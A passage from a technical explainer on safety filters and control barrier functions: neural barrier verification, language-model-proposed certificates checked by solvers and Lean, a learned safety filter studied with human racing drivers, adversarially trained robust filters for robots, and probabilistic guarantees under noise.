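Five metres closer to the wall, the same calculation gives −2.05. The barrier condition holds there, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. If we split the cell at 20 m/s, the slower half has h ≥ 4 m and ḣ ≥ −1, so the sum is at least 1, which verifies the condition for that half. The faster half needs to be split further.

Much of the looseness comes from treating −v and +v as unrelated. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of the state instead of two constants. In the example, −v and +v then cancel exactly.

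For a real network, the calculation on one cell goes as follows.

1. **The network's value.** Each neuron applies a curved function, here the hyperbolic tangent, to a weighted sum of its inputs. Within the cell that sum stays between known limits, and between those limits two straight lines enclose the curve. Substituting the lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state with h between them.

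2. **The gradient.** This is the new part of the method. By the chain rule, the gradient of h is a product of matrices, one per layer, and each contains slopes of the curved function. Two straight lines can enclose each slope as well, but a product of two uncertain quantities p and q is not linear. The remedy is an inequality from the 1970s. Since p − p_min and q − q_min are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives pq ≥ p_min·q + q_min·p − p_min·q_min, which is linear in p and q.

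3. **The dynamics.** The verifier replaces f and g by their linear approximations at the cell's centre, plus a guaranteed limit on the error. It then multiplies them by the gradient with the same inequality.

4. **The command.** The command enters ḣ linearly, so the best setting of each actuator is one of its two limits. The verifier needs only one allowed command that works. The filter remains free to choose a different one later, closer to the nominal command.

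5. **The decision.** If the lower bound on ḣ + γh is non-negative wherever h might be, the cell passes. If the upper bound is negative at a state where h is non-negative, that state is a counterexample and the barrier is invalid. Otherwise the verifier cuts the cell in two along its longest edge and tries again.

The cells are triangles for two state variables, tetrahedra for three, and the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. A linear function on a cell takes its extreme values at the corners, and each cell has only one more corner than the system has state variables. The verifier can process many cells at once on a graphics card.

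The cells that need the most cutting lie where h or ḣ + γh is close to zero. The method would fail on the car's barrier, because full braking only just satisfies the condition at the edge, so any looseness leaves some cells undecided. The fix from the previous section, building the barrier for 4 m/s² when the brakes deliver 5, provides a margin. Full braking then gives ḣ = v/4, which is positive whenever the car is moving towards the wall.

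### Solvers and running times

The usual alternative is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. Engineers use it to look for a state that violates the barrier condition. If the solver proves that none exists, the barrier is valid. The solver works with the network's exact formula, so it gets very slow as the network grows.

Vertovec and colleagues compared their bound propagation method with the SMT solver dReal on the same networks. Their six benchmarks have two to four state variables. For two networks with two layers of 64 neurons, bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal timed out on two others, which bound propagation finished in 25 and 145 seconds; the slower of these had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. No dReal times are given for the remaining two, one of which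 was the slowest case for bound propagation, at 36 minutes and about three million cells. The tests ran on a desktop with an old graphics card, so better hardware would shorten all of these times.

All of these networks passed, but the authors had trained them for the purpose. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) later ran the whole procedure, including training, on eight systems under a time limit and obtained a certified barrier for four. All four held up when they applied the exact conditions without any numerical tolerance. This was not true of the other tools they tested. For example, only five of eight certificates from the neural tool FOSSIL 2.0 held up.

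### An exact test for ReLU networks

Bound propagation can leave a cell undecided, but for ReLU networks, a common type, there is a condition that holds if and only if the set is invariant. Each neuron in a ReLU network outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. This divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and within each region h is a linear function, w·x + b. The difficulty is at the boundaries between regions, where the slope of h jumps and ḣ has no single value.

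In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove a version of Nagumo's condition that covers the creases. The set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at all the edge points in every region that the edge h = 0 passes through. A point on a crease must pass the test for each such region it belongs to.

The algorithm first finds one region on the edge by repeatedly halving the line between a safe point and an unsafe one. It then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has listed all such regions, assuming that the edge is a single connected surface. In each region, an optimiser searches for a point where w·f(x) is negative, which would disprove the certificate because the machine leaves the set there. If the optimiser finds none, it may have missed one, so for nonlinear systems dReal has to confirm the result. The dReal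 check can also be inconclusive, when it shows only that a slightly stricter version of the condition fails.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems:

| State variables | Largest network (hidden neurons) | Running time (s) | Verified | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 4–774 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 192 | 5–19,686 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 8–22,571 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 348–31,113 | 2 | 2 |

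Seven of the 24 were not valid barriers. An earlier exact method could not have shown this, because it could verify a certificate but not refute one. A disproof removes the safety guarantee, but it does not mean that the machine will hit something. It shows that the machine can leave the set from at least one point, and the machine may never reach that point or may leave the set without hitting anything.

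The test shows that one fixed controller keeps the machine in the set. It does not account for commands, which is an important limitation for safety filters. Engineers can still use the verified controller as the fallback in a switching filter.

### The distance to real robots

Checking a network of 24 neurons took more than eight hours for a system with six state variables. Wang and colleagues list learned safety systems with many more dimensions: 36 for a four-legged robot, 133 for car racing with a human driver and 200 for simulated city driving. These systems use value functions learned by reinforcement learning, and no one has verified them in the sense used in this section. A system that works from camera images takes in about 49,000 numbers at a time.

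Faster computers alone will not close this gap. Halving every axis once cuts a 36-dimensional space into 69 billion cells and a 133-dimensional one into about 10⁴⁰. Adaptive cutting avoids many of these cells, but there is no sign in the benchmarks that it avoids enough. A more practical route is to verify a barrier for a simplified model with a few variables, such as position and velocity, and treat whatever the model omits as a bounded disturbance. Finding a bound that holds is then again a problem.

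### Certificates proposed by a language model

The proof does not depend on where the barrier h came from, just as it did not depend on where the command came from, so a language model can propose h. If the checker is sound, it will not certify an invalid barrier, so a wrong proposal only wastes computing time.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model also had to design a controller. On a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. When the models also received examples from similar solved problems and could revise their proposals after failed checks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 and ChatGPT-4o solved 46.

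Those scores overstate what the models could do on realistic machines. In one published example with four state variables, each variable has its own actuator of unlimited strength. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark and dropped all nine with five or more variables. In those nine, the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms, or the extra variables had little connection to the rest of the system.

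The checking was also less strict than it should be when the proposer is untrusted. A language model chose the solvers and approximated functions they could not handle. A proof about an approximation applies to the original system only if someone bounds the difference between the two, as Vertovec and colleagues do for the dynamics.

Cao and colleagues separate the two roles more strictly. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a certificate, and the software fixes the list of conditions to prove. A quick test on a few thousand sampled states discards bad proposals, but passing it does not count as proof. Each condition then goes either to SMT solvers or directly to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. Conditions that the solvers cannot settle also go to Lean. The model writes the Lean proof too, but it cannot change the statement being proved, and the software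 rejects proofs that contain placeholders or extra assumptions.

One of their examples is small enough to follow. A system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which makes the safe set the unit disc, together with a controller that stays within the actuator limits. Solvers confirmed three of the four conditions. The fourth, that h increases everywhere on the unit circle, contains a cosine, and the only applicable solver timed out. There,

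ḣ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The third is at least −0.7, because |x₁x₂| is at most one half, and the last is never negative. So ḣ ≥ 0.3. Lean rejected the model's first two attempts to write this proof, because of a wrong lemma name and a syntax problem, and accepted the third.

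In the full benchmark of 105 systems, which also includes stability problems, 81 certificates passed, 63 of them without feedback. Most of the 24 failures were timeouts, which are not evidence that those systems are unsafe. The 81 successes depend partly on trusting the solvers, which settled 253 of the 296 conditions; the other 43 went to Lean. On 14 new systems with five to ten interacting variables, 8 certificates passed.

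The proposer can also be a small model. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 examples. They made each example by choosing a barrier first and then constructing dynamics for which it was valid. On 1,000 new systems made the same way, 61% of the model's proposals passed a sum-of-squares check. The rate fell from 82% with two variables to 50% with five, while FOSSIL 2.0's rate fell from 95% to 24%. Every test system was built to have a polynomial barrier, so these rates may not carry over to the systems engineers meet in practice. The check also uses rounded arithmetic, and when Cao and colleagues re-examined seven certificates from a different sum-of-squares tool, four failed under exact conditions.

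A valid certificate can still be of little use. The unit disc in the example keeps the system safe, but the obstacle is more than 1.8 units from the origin, so a filter built on that disc would forbid a lot of harmless movement. Cao and colleagues check the candidate set that the model produces and do not try to enlarge it.

### What a verified certificate leaves open

A verified certificate is a theorem about a set of equations. One benchmark used by Vertovec and colleagues is an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, modeled as a point with a position and a heading, flying at constant speed with no wind. The proof is correct for that model. To apply it to a real aircraft, someone has to bound the error in the equations, as for the truck. The verifier can then account for that error by widening the limits it already places on the dynamics.

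The certificate also covers only the states that the verifier examined. In the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top, the safe set limits the cart's position, and the verifier examines pole angles up to 30 degrees. The conditions don't require the barrier to keep the pole within that range. If the pole tips further, the proof no longer applies, even if the cart is still in the middle of the track.

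The unsafe region is also an input. The aircraft's obstacle is a disc of radius 0.2, and the verifier cannot detect that the real obstacle is wider or that there is a second one behind it. It also cannot detect such errors in a region that a language model derives from an everyday instruction.

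## Human racing drivers under a learned safety filter

Verifying a barrier requires equations of motion, and for many machines nobody has equations that are accurate enough. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) describes a safety filter built without them for a car in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The filter could observe the car and change its commands, but it had no formula for how the car would respond. Instead, a neural network learned from weeks of simulated driving how safe each command was. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, then ran a study in which 83 people drove the simulated car.

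The untrusted input here is the driver. The filter has no model of the driver's skill or intentions.

### The safety Bellman equation

Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x. In the study, it is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. It becomes negative when the car leaves the track or hits something. The filter acts 30 times a second, so time advances in steps of 1/30 of a second. Let x′ be the state one step after x if the car receives command u.

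The margin describes only the present, and a car can still be on the track when it is already bound to leave it. What matters is the smallest margin the car will ever have, assuming perfect driving from now on:

V(x) = max over all command sequences of the minimum of ℓ over all future steps.

No computer can try every endless sequence of commands, but the definition splits into now and later. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the present one or the smallest from the next step onwards. The driver cannot change the present margin. For the rest, the best choice is the command that leads to the next state with the highest V. Therefore

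V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(x′)}.

This is the safety Bellman equation, the basis of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in discrete time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards over time. The safety version counts only the worst moment, so a fast lap can't make up for a crash, as it could in a sum.

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. From any state in this set, some sequence of commands avoids failure forever. From any state outside it, every sequence eventually leads to failure, so no filter can protect a larger set. The barrier for the car and the wall, h = D − v²/(2a), is an example of V, because full braking is the best that car can do.

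V measures the safety of a state, but a filter has to judge a command. Oh and colleagues therefore use a function of both,

Q(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), V(x′)},

which is the smallest future margin if the car carries out u for one step and drives perfectly afterwards. The best command gives V(x) = max_u Q(x, u), and substituting this for V(x′) leaves an equation in Q alone:

Q(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), max_u′ Q(x′, u′)}.

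The filter can judge a command without predicting x′, because Q already accounts for the command's consequences. It only has to evaluate Q, while the filters in the earlier sections needed the dynamics at every step to calculate ḣ.

### Overriding at the edge or correcting before it

The simplest filter based on V leaves the driver's command unchanged while V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, the filter replaces it with the fallback command, the one with the highest Q. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort safety filter.

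Their own design, which they call a human-centered safety filter, chooses the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x),

where κ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This is the Q-CBF condition, a control barrier function condition written in terms of Q. It allows V to lose at most a fixed share of its value in one step. The paper calls this number γ, but it works in the opposite direction from the gain γ of the earlier sections, since a higher κ makes the filter intervene sooner.

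In the example of the car and the wall, coasting at 20 m/s for one step, a thirtieth of a second, reduces V by 0.67 m. The study used κ = 0.7, which lets V fall by at most 30% per step, so the Q-CBF filter allows coasting as long as V is at least 2.2 m. It requires braking at 0.5 m/s² when V is 2 m, 2.75 m/s² at 1 m, about 3.9 m/s² at half a metre, and the full 5 m/s² at zero. The last-resort filter would allow coasting, or even full throttle, until V was zero and then apply the full 5 m/s² at once. At this speed, the Q-CBF filter starts braking only about a ninth of a second earlier.

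To prove safety, suppose V(x) ≥ 0. The fallback command has Q(x, u) = V(x), which is at least κV(x), so at least one command qualifies. Any qualifying command gives V(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) ≥ κV(x) ≥ 0, where the first inequality holds because Q(x, u) is the smaller of ℓ(x) and V(x′). The next state is therefore also in the safe set, and the same argument applies there. After n steps, V is at least κⁿ times its starting value, similar to the exponential bound for ordinary barriers.

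As its first step, the paper states that some command qualifies in every state, but this is true only inside the safe set. If V(x) is negative, κV(x) is higher than V(x), and no command has a Q that high. A car that has already left the safe set can only use the fallback, which may still work if the situation is better than Q indicates.

The last-resort filter has a different gap because it checks only the current state, not the command. It can let a car with V = 0.3 m coast for one more step, which takes V to −0.37 m. In practice, a designer has to make the filter take over slightly before V reaches zero. The Q-CBF condition avoids this problem because Q accounts for the step the driver is about to take.

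### Learning Q by driving

All of this assumes the exact Q, which no grid method can compute for the racing filter's 133 inputs. These include speed, tyre slip and the distances to the track's edge in eleven directions, mostly from the last four steps, along with the curvature of the road ahead and the nearest opponent's position and speed.

Reinforcement learning cannot use the safety Bellman equation as it stands, because the equation has many solutions. If no margin is ever below −100 m, for example, a function that equals −100 everywhere satisfies it. The true V is the largest solution, but repeated updates may settle on a different one. In 2019, Jaime Fernández Fisac, who is also one of the racing study's authors, and colleagues introduced a discounted version:

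V(x) = (1 − β)ℓ(x) + β min{ℓ(x), max_u V(x′)}, with β between 0 and 1.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) gives a short proof that this version, written for Q, has a single solution. When two guesses for Q are updated, the term (1 − β)ℓ(x) is the same for both and cancels from their difference. Taking the maximum over commands, or the minimum with the same ℓ(x), cannot widen the gap between the guesses, so each update multiplies the largest gap by at most β. With the study's β of 0.992, the gap halves about every 86 updates or faster. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another form of discounting that converges faster.

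Discounting changes the solution of the equation. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets β as the probability that the episode continues for another step, and notes that the exact value returns only as β approaches 1. At β = 0.992, an episode lasts 125 steps on average, or about four seconds. Failures beyond that count for less, so the discounted V is never lower than the true one and may be positive in a state where failure is already unavoidable. Suppose a car that can no longer avoid leaving the track has a margin of 10 m at every step until the last, when it is 1 m outside. Its discounted value k steps earlier is 10 − 11βᵏ, which is already positive 12 steps, or 0.4 seconds, before the failure. Real margins shrink more gradually, but the error still makes states look safer than they are.

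Training the filter cannot be proven to find even the discounted solution. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves, for a closely related equation, that learning converges with probability 1 if the program stores a separate value for every state and command and keeps exploring forever. The paper notes that versions with deep neural networks lack this guarantee.

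Oh and colleagues trained one network to estimate Q and another to choose the fallback command, each with three layers of 256 neurons. Training for 12.8 million steps took more than three weeks, mostly because the simulator runs only in real time. After a crash, the simulator resets the car to a standstill on the track, and a stationary car provides little data about danger. The researchers therefore let another driving program bring the car up to speed for up to 25 seconds before each episode. They then gave the car random commands, or the commands with the lowest estimated Q, to put it in danger. In 40% of cases, they applied full throttle and no brakes during this phase to imitate a person who misses a braking point.

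### What the network does not inherit from the proof

The proof depends on the inequality V(x′) ≥ Q(x, u), which a trained network satisfies only approximately. A bound on the network's error would not by itself restore the guarantee. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the true value, the command with the best estimate may still be up to 2ε worse than the best command, and this loss can recur at every step. With an error of 1 cm and 30 steps a second, the car could lose up to 60 cm of true margin every second, even under the fallback.

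While building the filter, the researchers first tried searching all possible commands for the one closest to the driver's with a high enough Q, but this gave "unsatisfactory safety metrics". A likely reason is that such a search tends to find commands whose safety the network overestimates. In the final version, the filter tests 2,000 commands at each step on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback command, and takes the one nearest to the driver's that satisfies the condition. Safety therefore depends partly on the fallback network, and the correction is the smallest along that line rather than the smallest possible.

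The theory also assumes that x and u determine what happens next, but the 133 numbers are only observations and don't include what the other driver is about to do. The researchers treated the opponent as part of the environment, not as an adversary. An opponent trying to cause a collision can always swerve into the car beside it, so a filter required to be safe against every possible opponent would forbid racing side by side. Training against an adversary also requires controlling the opponents, which Assetto Corsa didn't let the researchers do.

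Oh and colleagues say that any theoretical guarantee requires the learned barrier to be valid, which they did not try to establish. The exact methods of the previous section cannot handle a network of this size, so the case for the racing filter depends on how it performed.

### The study

The researchers divided the 83 unpaid participants into three groups with similar self-reported driving experience. The average was just above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant that someone could drive but had never raced. One group of 29 drove with the Q-CBF filter, another 29 drove with the last-resort filter, and the remaining 25 drove without help. Both filters used the same networks, so they differed only in how they intervened.

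Participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with one slower Mazda to overtake. They first drove for five minutes without assistance, then for ten minutes under their group's assigned condition. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of every correction the filter made. To control for a placebo effect, the researchers told all participants, including the unassisted group, that they might be receiving AI assistance. A third session of five minutes without assistance tested whether participants had come to depend on the filter.

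The Q-CBF group had almost no failures. It left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group and had significantly fewer failures overall. It also did slightly better than the last-resort group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Collisions did not differ significantly between the Q-CBF group and either of the other groups. The paper suggests that unassisted drivers often carried too much speed out of an overtaking attempt and ran off the track, so some dangerous passes were not counted as collisions.

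These results are good, but they cover less than five hours of driving, with twenty-nine people driving for ten minutes each. Even with no failures in that time, a true rate of one failure every 97 minutes would be consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level. The participants were ordinary people trying to race well, and none of them tried to defeat the filter. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about adversarial commands, which the proof for an exact Q would cover.

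### Control, smoothness and satisfaction

Oh and colleagues measure the driver's agency by the distance between the driver's command and the command that reaches the car. Steering, throttle and brake are each on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Q-CBF filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the modification | 0.184 | 0.305 |

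The Q-CBF filter intervened about 50% more often than the last-resort filter, but its average modification was 40% smaller. Comparing the size of modifications favours the Q-CBF filter by design, because it minimises that size at each step. If agency meant being left alone as much of the time as possible, the last-resort filter would do better.

The participants' own ratings are therefore more informative. After each session they rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" on a five-point scale. Drivers with the Q-CBF filter reported significantly more control and a smoother drive than drivers with the last-resort filter, whose ratings on both fell from the first session to the second. In recordings of the car's motion, the Q-CBF group's commands also changed less abruptly and the car jerked less. The Q-CBF group was also significantly more satisfied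 than either of the other groups.

The data do not establish the authors' conclusion that their filter does not compromise agency or comfort compared with having no filter. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both, though the difference from the Q-CBF group was not statistically significant. With groups of 29 and 25, a simple comparison has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 of a standard deviation or larger, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of agency.

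Some of the questionnaire was also unreliable. It measured each quality with one positive and one negative statement, and the researchers checked whether answers to the two agreed, using a coefficient with a customary minimum of 0.7. The coefficient was between 0.71 and 0.78 for agency, comfort and satisfaction, 0.67 for confidence in driving safely, and only 0.18 for predictability. The finding that people considered the last-resort filter unpredictable is therefore weakly supported.

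The researchers picked κ = 0.7 by trying the filter themselves. They later tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 for ten minutes each, with a trained driving program in place of a person. Higher values gave smoother driving but larger changes to the commands, and 0.7 was the best compromise when they weighted command changes, abruptness and jerk equally. If Q is exact, κ affects only the feel of the car, but if Q is approximate, κ also determines how close the car comes to the edge, where errors in Q matter most.

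### Drivers who lean on the filter

Oh and colleagues list several limitations of their work. The filter does nothing to make the car faster. Differences in lap time between the groups were not significant, although only the Q-CBF group averaged a final lap under three minutes in the second session. The filter reacts only to immediate threats, so it doesn't prepare drivers for situations that require planning ahead. The arrows on the screen may themselves have changed how people drove.

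The paper treats over-reliance as a greater concern. In the third session, when the assistance was removed, the unassisted group continued to improve, while both filter groups became slower than they had been with help and slightly slower than the unassisted group. These differences were again not significant, but a driver who no longer needs to find the braking point has less reason to learn it. The paper proposes an extra layer that coaches the driver with cues before the filter has to act.

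Fighter pilots, unlike the racing drivers, have good reason to prefer a late override, because they fly close to the ground on purpose. The F-16's Auto GCAS is a last-resort filter designed around that preference. One of its developers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it locates the jet by GPS and inertial navigation, reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points, and constantly recalculates a recovery path. If that path would hit the profile, the system takes over and pulls up at 5g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers based the timing on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits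 the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped to develop the system, also says it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Older F-16s with analog flight computers cannot run it. It also does not protect against mid-air collisions, which cause about 24% of F-16 losses according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*.

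## A filter trained against an opponent that chooses the disturbance

The racing filter treated the other driver as part of the environment. Some of the same researchers have since built a filter on the harsher assumption that disturbances are chosen to make the machine fail. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes training the filter against a second neural network that chooses the disturbance.

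### Safety as a game

Let x′ = f(x, u, d) be the next state when the controller commands u and the disturbance is d. The disturbance can be anything within a stated set, such as a push of up to 50 newtons in any direction. As before, ℓ(x) is the safety margin, which is negative after a failure. The controller tries to keep the smallest future margin high and the opponent tries to make it low, which turns the safety Bellman equation into the Isaacs equation:

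V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d))}.

The order of max and min determines who moves first. Here the controller commits to a command, and the opponent then picks the disturbance knowing that command. Suppose a robot must step left or right, and falls if someone shoves it in the direction it is stepping. The robot falls every time if it chooses first, but it can always step the other way if the opponent has to choose first.

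Oh and colleagues give the opponent this advantage, so the guarantee covers an attacker who can read each command before reacting. Wind doesn't react to commands, so the filter may be more cautious than necessary against it. Sometimes the order in which the controller and opponent choose makes no difference. If a car's brakes deliver less than commanded, the controller's best choice is full braking and the opponent's is the largest shortfall, regardless of what the other chooses.

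The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal robust safe set. From any state in this set, some controller avoids failure forever under every allowed disturbance. The set is maximal because, from any state outside it, the opponent has a disturbance that causes failure for every controller we might choose. For the car whose brakes may deliver up to 1 m/s² less than the nominal 5 m/s², this is the set we got earlier by building h from the worst-case braking of 4 m/s².

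To judge a command without equations of motion, the filter again uses a function Q, now with the disturbance as a third input:

Q(x, u, d) = min{ℓ(x), V(f(x, u, d))}.

It picks the command closest to the nominal one that satisfies

min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ κV(x).

The proof adds a minimum over the disturbance d to the racing filter's proof. It shows that if Q is exact, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there for every nominal command and every allowed disturbance.

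### Training the two players

Computing Q exactly is infeasible for a machine with dozens of state variables, so Oh and colleagues train three networks together in a simulator. The first estimates Q using a discounted form of the Isaacs equation. The second chooses commands that raise Q. The third takes both the state and the command as input and chooses disturbances that lower Q.

The disturbance network learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to the best response to the controller's current behavior. *MAGICS* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm, proves that this kind of two-speed training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing slightly, given that the disturbance network adapts to any change in the controller.

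That opponent has learned to beat one particular controller, but the filter has to check commands from any source. The researchers therefore train another disturbance network against many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. When the filter operates, it takes this network's output, d̃, as the worst disturbance and checks whether Q(x, u, d̃) ≥ κV(x). This takes little computation because the filter does not search over all disturbances.

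### A pendulum and a four-legged robot

The first test was a simulated inverted pendulum that fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees. At that angle, the motor needs 8.7 of the 10 rad/s² it can supply to counter gravity, and up to another 0.5 to counter the disturbance. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, the researchers could also solve the Isaacs equation on a grid. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one from the grid and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed barriers, one of which ignored the motor's limits.

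They then froze each of the three filters, numerically computed the worst disturbance against it, and ran 20 trajectories starting near the edge of its safe set. None of the filters failed. So the learned filter's advantage on the pendulum was the extra room it allowed.

The second test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The opponent could push on any point of the torso with up to 50 N, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot failed 84% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time with a last-resort filter, which switched back and forth so often that the robot made little progress. With the Q-CBF filter it never failed, and it kept walking forward.

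Zero failures in 50 trials is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The choice of opponent is a bigger problem, because in all the quadruped trials the pushes came from the same disturbance network that the Q-CBF filter uses to predict them. The pendulum test was fairer in this respect, because the researchers computed a new attack against each finished filter.

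### Why beating a trained opponent proves less

The theorem requires a minimum over all disturbances, but the network supplies only one disturbance for each state and command. If that disturbance is not the worst one, Q(x, u, d̃) is higher than the true minimum, so a weak opponent always makes commands look safer than they are.

Suppose a push from the left would reduce the robot's future margin to 3 cm, and a push from the right would reduce it to −2 cm. If the disturbance network has converged on pushing from the left, every small change may weaken its attack, so training may never reach the push from the right. The filter then approves a command that can lead to a fall. Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance networks whose parameters are close to those of the trained one, and only if the trained one is locally optimal. They also acknowledge that the learned filter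 lacks the guarantees of the exact solution, and suggest checking it after training by statistical calibration or by simulating ahead while the robot runs.

A new opponent trained against the finished filter would be better evidence, though still not a proof. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of filter in a game where two robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They define a policy's exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and the policy's result against the best possible opponent. Nobody can compute that opponent for a robot like this, so they report the net win rate of the strongest opponent they tried. Their method scored best among nine and performed well on a real robot against a human player, but a stronger opponent could only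 raise the measured exploitability.

Someone also has to choose the set of disturbances, and for a robot that works from camera images it may not be obvious what a disturbance is. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let the opponent alter the predictions of a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. If the opponent can alter them too freely, the model predicts impossible outcomes. In one of their examples, a car's steering sometimes turns the wrong way. Driving straight is safe because there is no steering to reverse, but an unrestricted opponent can still make the model predict that the car will turn into the obstacle. The researchers limited the alterations to those that recorded data made plausible, and the failure rate of a real robot arm fell from 44% to 13%. Because the set depends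 on that data, it may omit things an attacker could do that never happened during recording.

### When the noise has no limit

Engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which allows pushes of any size, though large ones are very unlikely. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that, under such noise, a system updated in steps will eventually leave its safe set with probability 1, whatever the controller does.

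Continuous time allows exceptions, but they are easy to get wrong. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample to a 2021 theorem that was supposed to guarantee safety with probability 1. The paper also derives a modified condition that does guarantee it, and discusses the role of unlimited commands in such results.

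For most purposes, the useful quantity is the N-step exit probability, the chance of leaving the safe set at least once in the next N steps. Mestres and colleagues call h a probabilistic CBF if, at every state in the safe set, some command satisfies

P(h(x′) ≥ κh(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk allowed per step. A machine that is still safe has at least a 1 − δ chance of being safe one step later, so its chance of staying safe for N steps is at least (1 − δ)^N.

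This number shrinks quickly. Suppose a machine makes 50 steps a second and has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the safe set at each step. An hour has 180,000 steps, so the chance of staying in the safe set for the whole hour is 0.9999^180,000, or about 1 in 66 million.

| Time | Steps | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 74% |
| 10 minutes | 30,000 | 5% |
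| 1 hour | 180,000 | 0.0000015% |

For a 99% chance of a safe hour, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 18 million. If the noise follows a bell curve, this is not much harder, since the safety margin only has to grow from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations. With a Laplace distribution, which produces large values more often, the margin has to grow from 6.0 to 11.3. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the shape of the noise distribution in a range where there is very little data.

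### Turning noise into a margin

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) computes the margin from quantiles. A quantile is the value that a random quantity stays below with a given probability. If the edge of the safe set is made of straight pieces and the noise simply adds to the next state, the only information the filter needs about the noise is how far it can push the machine towards each piece, except with some small probability.

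One of their simulations has a robot in a corridor one metre wide, with random sideways noise of standard deviation 3 cm at each step. The robot may leave the corridor in at most 10% of 20-step runs, which allows a risk of 0.53% per step, or 0.26% for each wall. The noise has a 0.26% chance of pushing the robot more than 8.4 cm towards a given wall, so the filter keeps the predicted next position at least 8.4 cm from both walls.

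The nominal controller in this simulation was designed to drive at a wall. Over 5,000 runs, the robot left the corridor 3.7% of the time, partly because only one wall was ever close. With an older method based on the expected value of h, the robot left in only 0.02% of runs. That method was far more cautious than necessary, and it had no solution when the researchers lowered the target to 1%.

If nobody knows the distribution, the filter can use one of the largest pushes in a recorded sample instead. The guarantee then consists of a limit on the exit probability and a level of confidence that the sample supports that limit. For 99% confidence about a quantile with tail probability δ, the formula of Teuwen and colleagues requires at least log(0.01)/log(1 − δ) independent samples. Guaranteeing the safe hour above would take more than 80 million samples even with a single wall, or about 19 days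 of recording at 50 samples a second.

Mestres and colleagues tried a probabilistic, data-based filter on a real Go2 robot crossing a slippery, sloping ramp. They recorded the disturbances over 5,000 steps on the same course. The robot consistently slid out of bounds with no filter and with an ordinary filter that ignored the disturbance. With the probabilistic filter, it succeeded in four of five runs.

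### An opponent who waits

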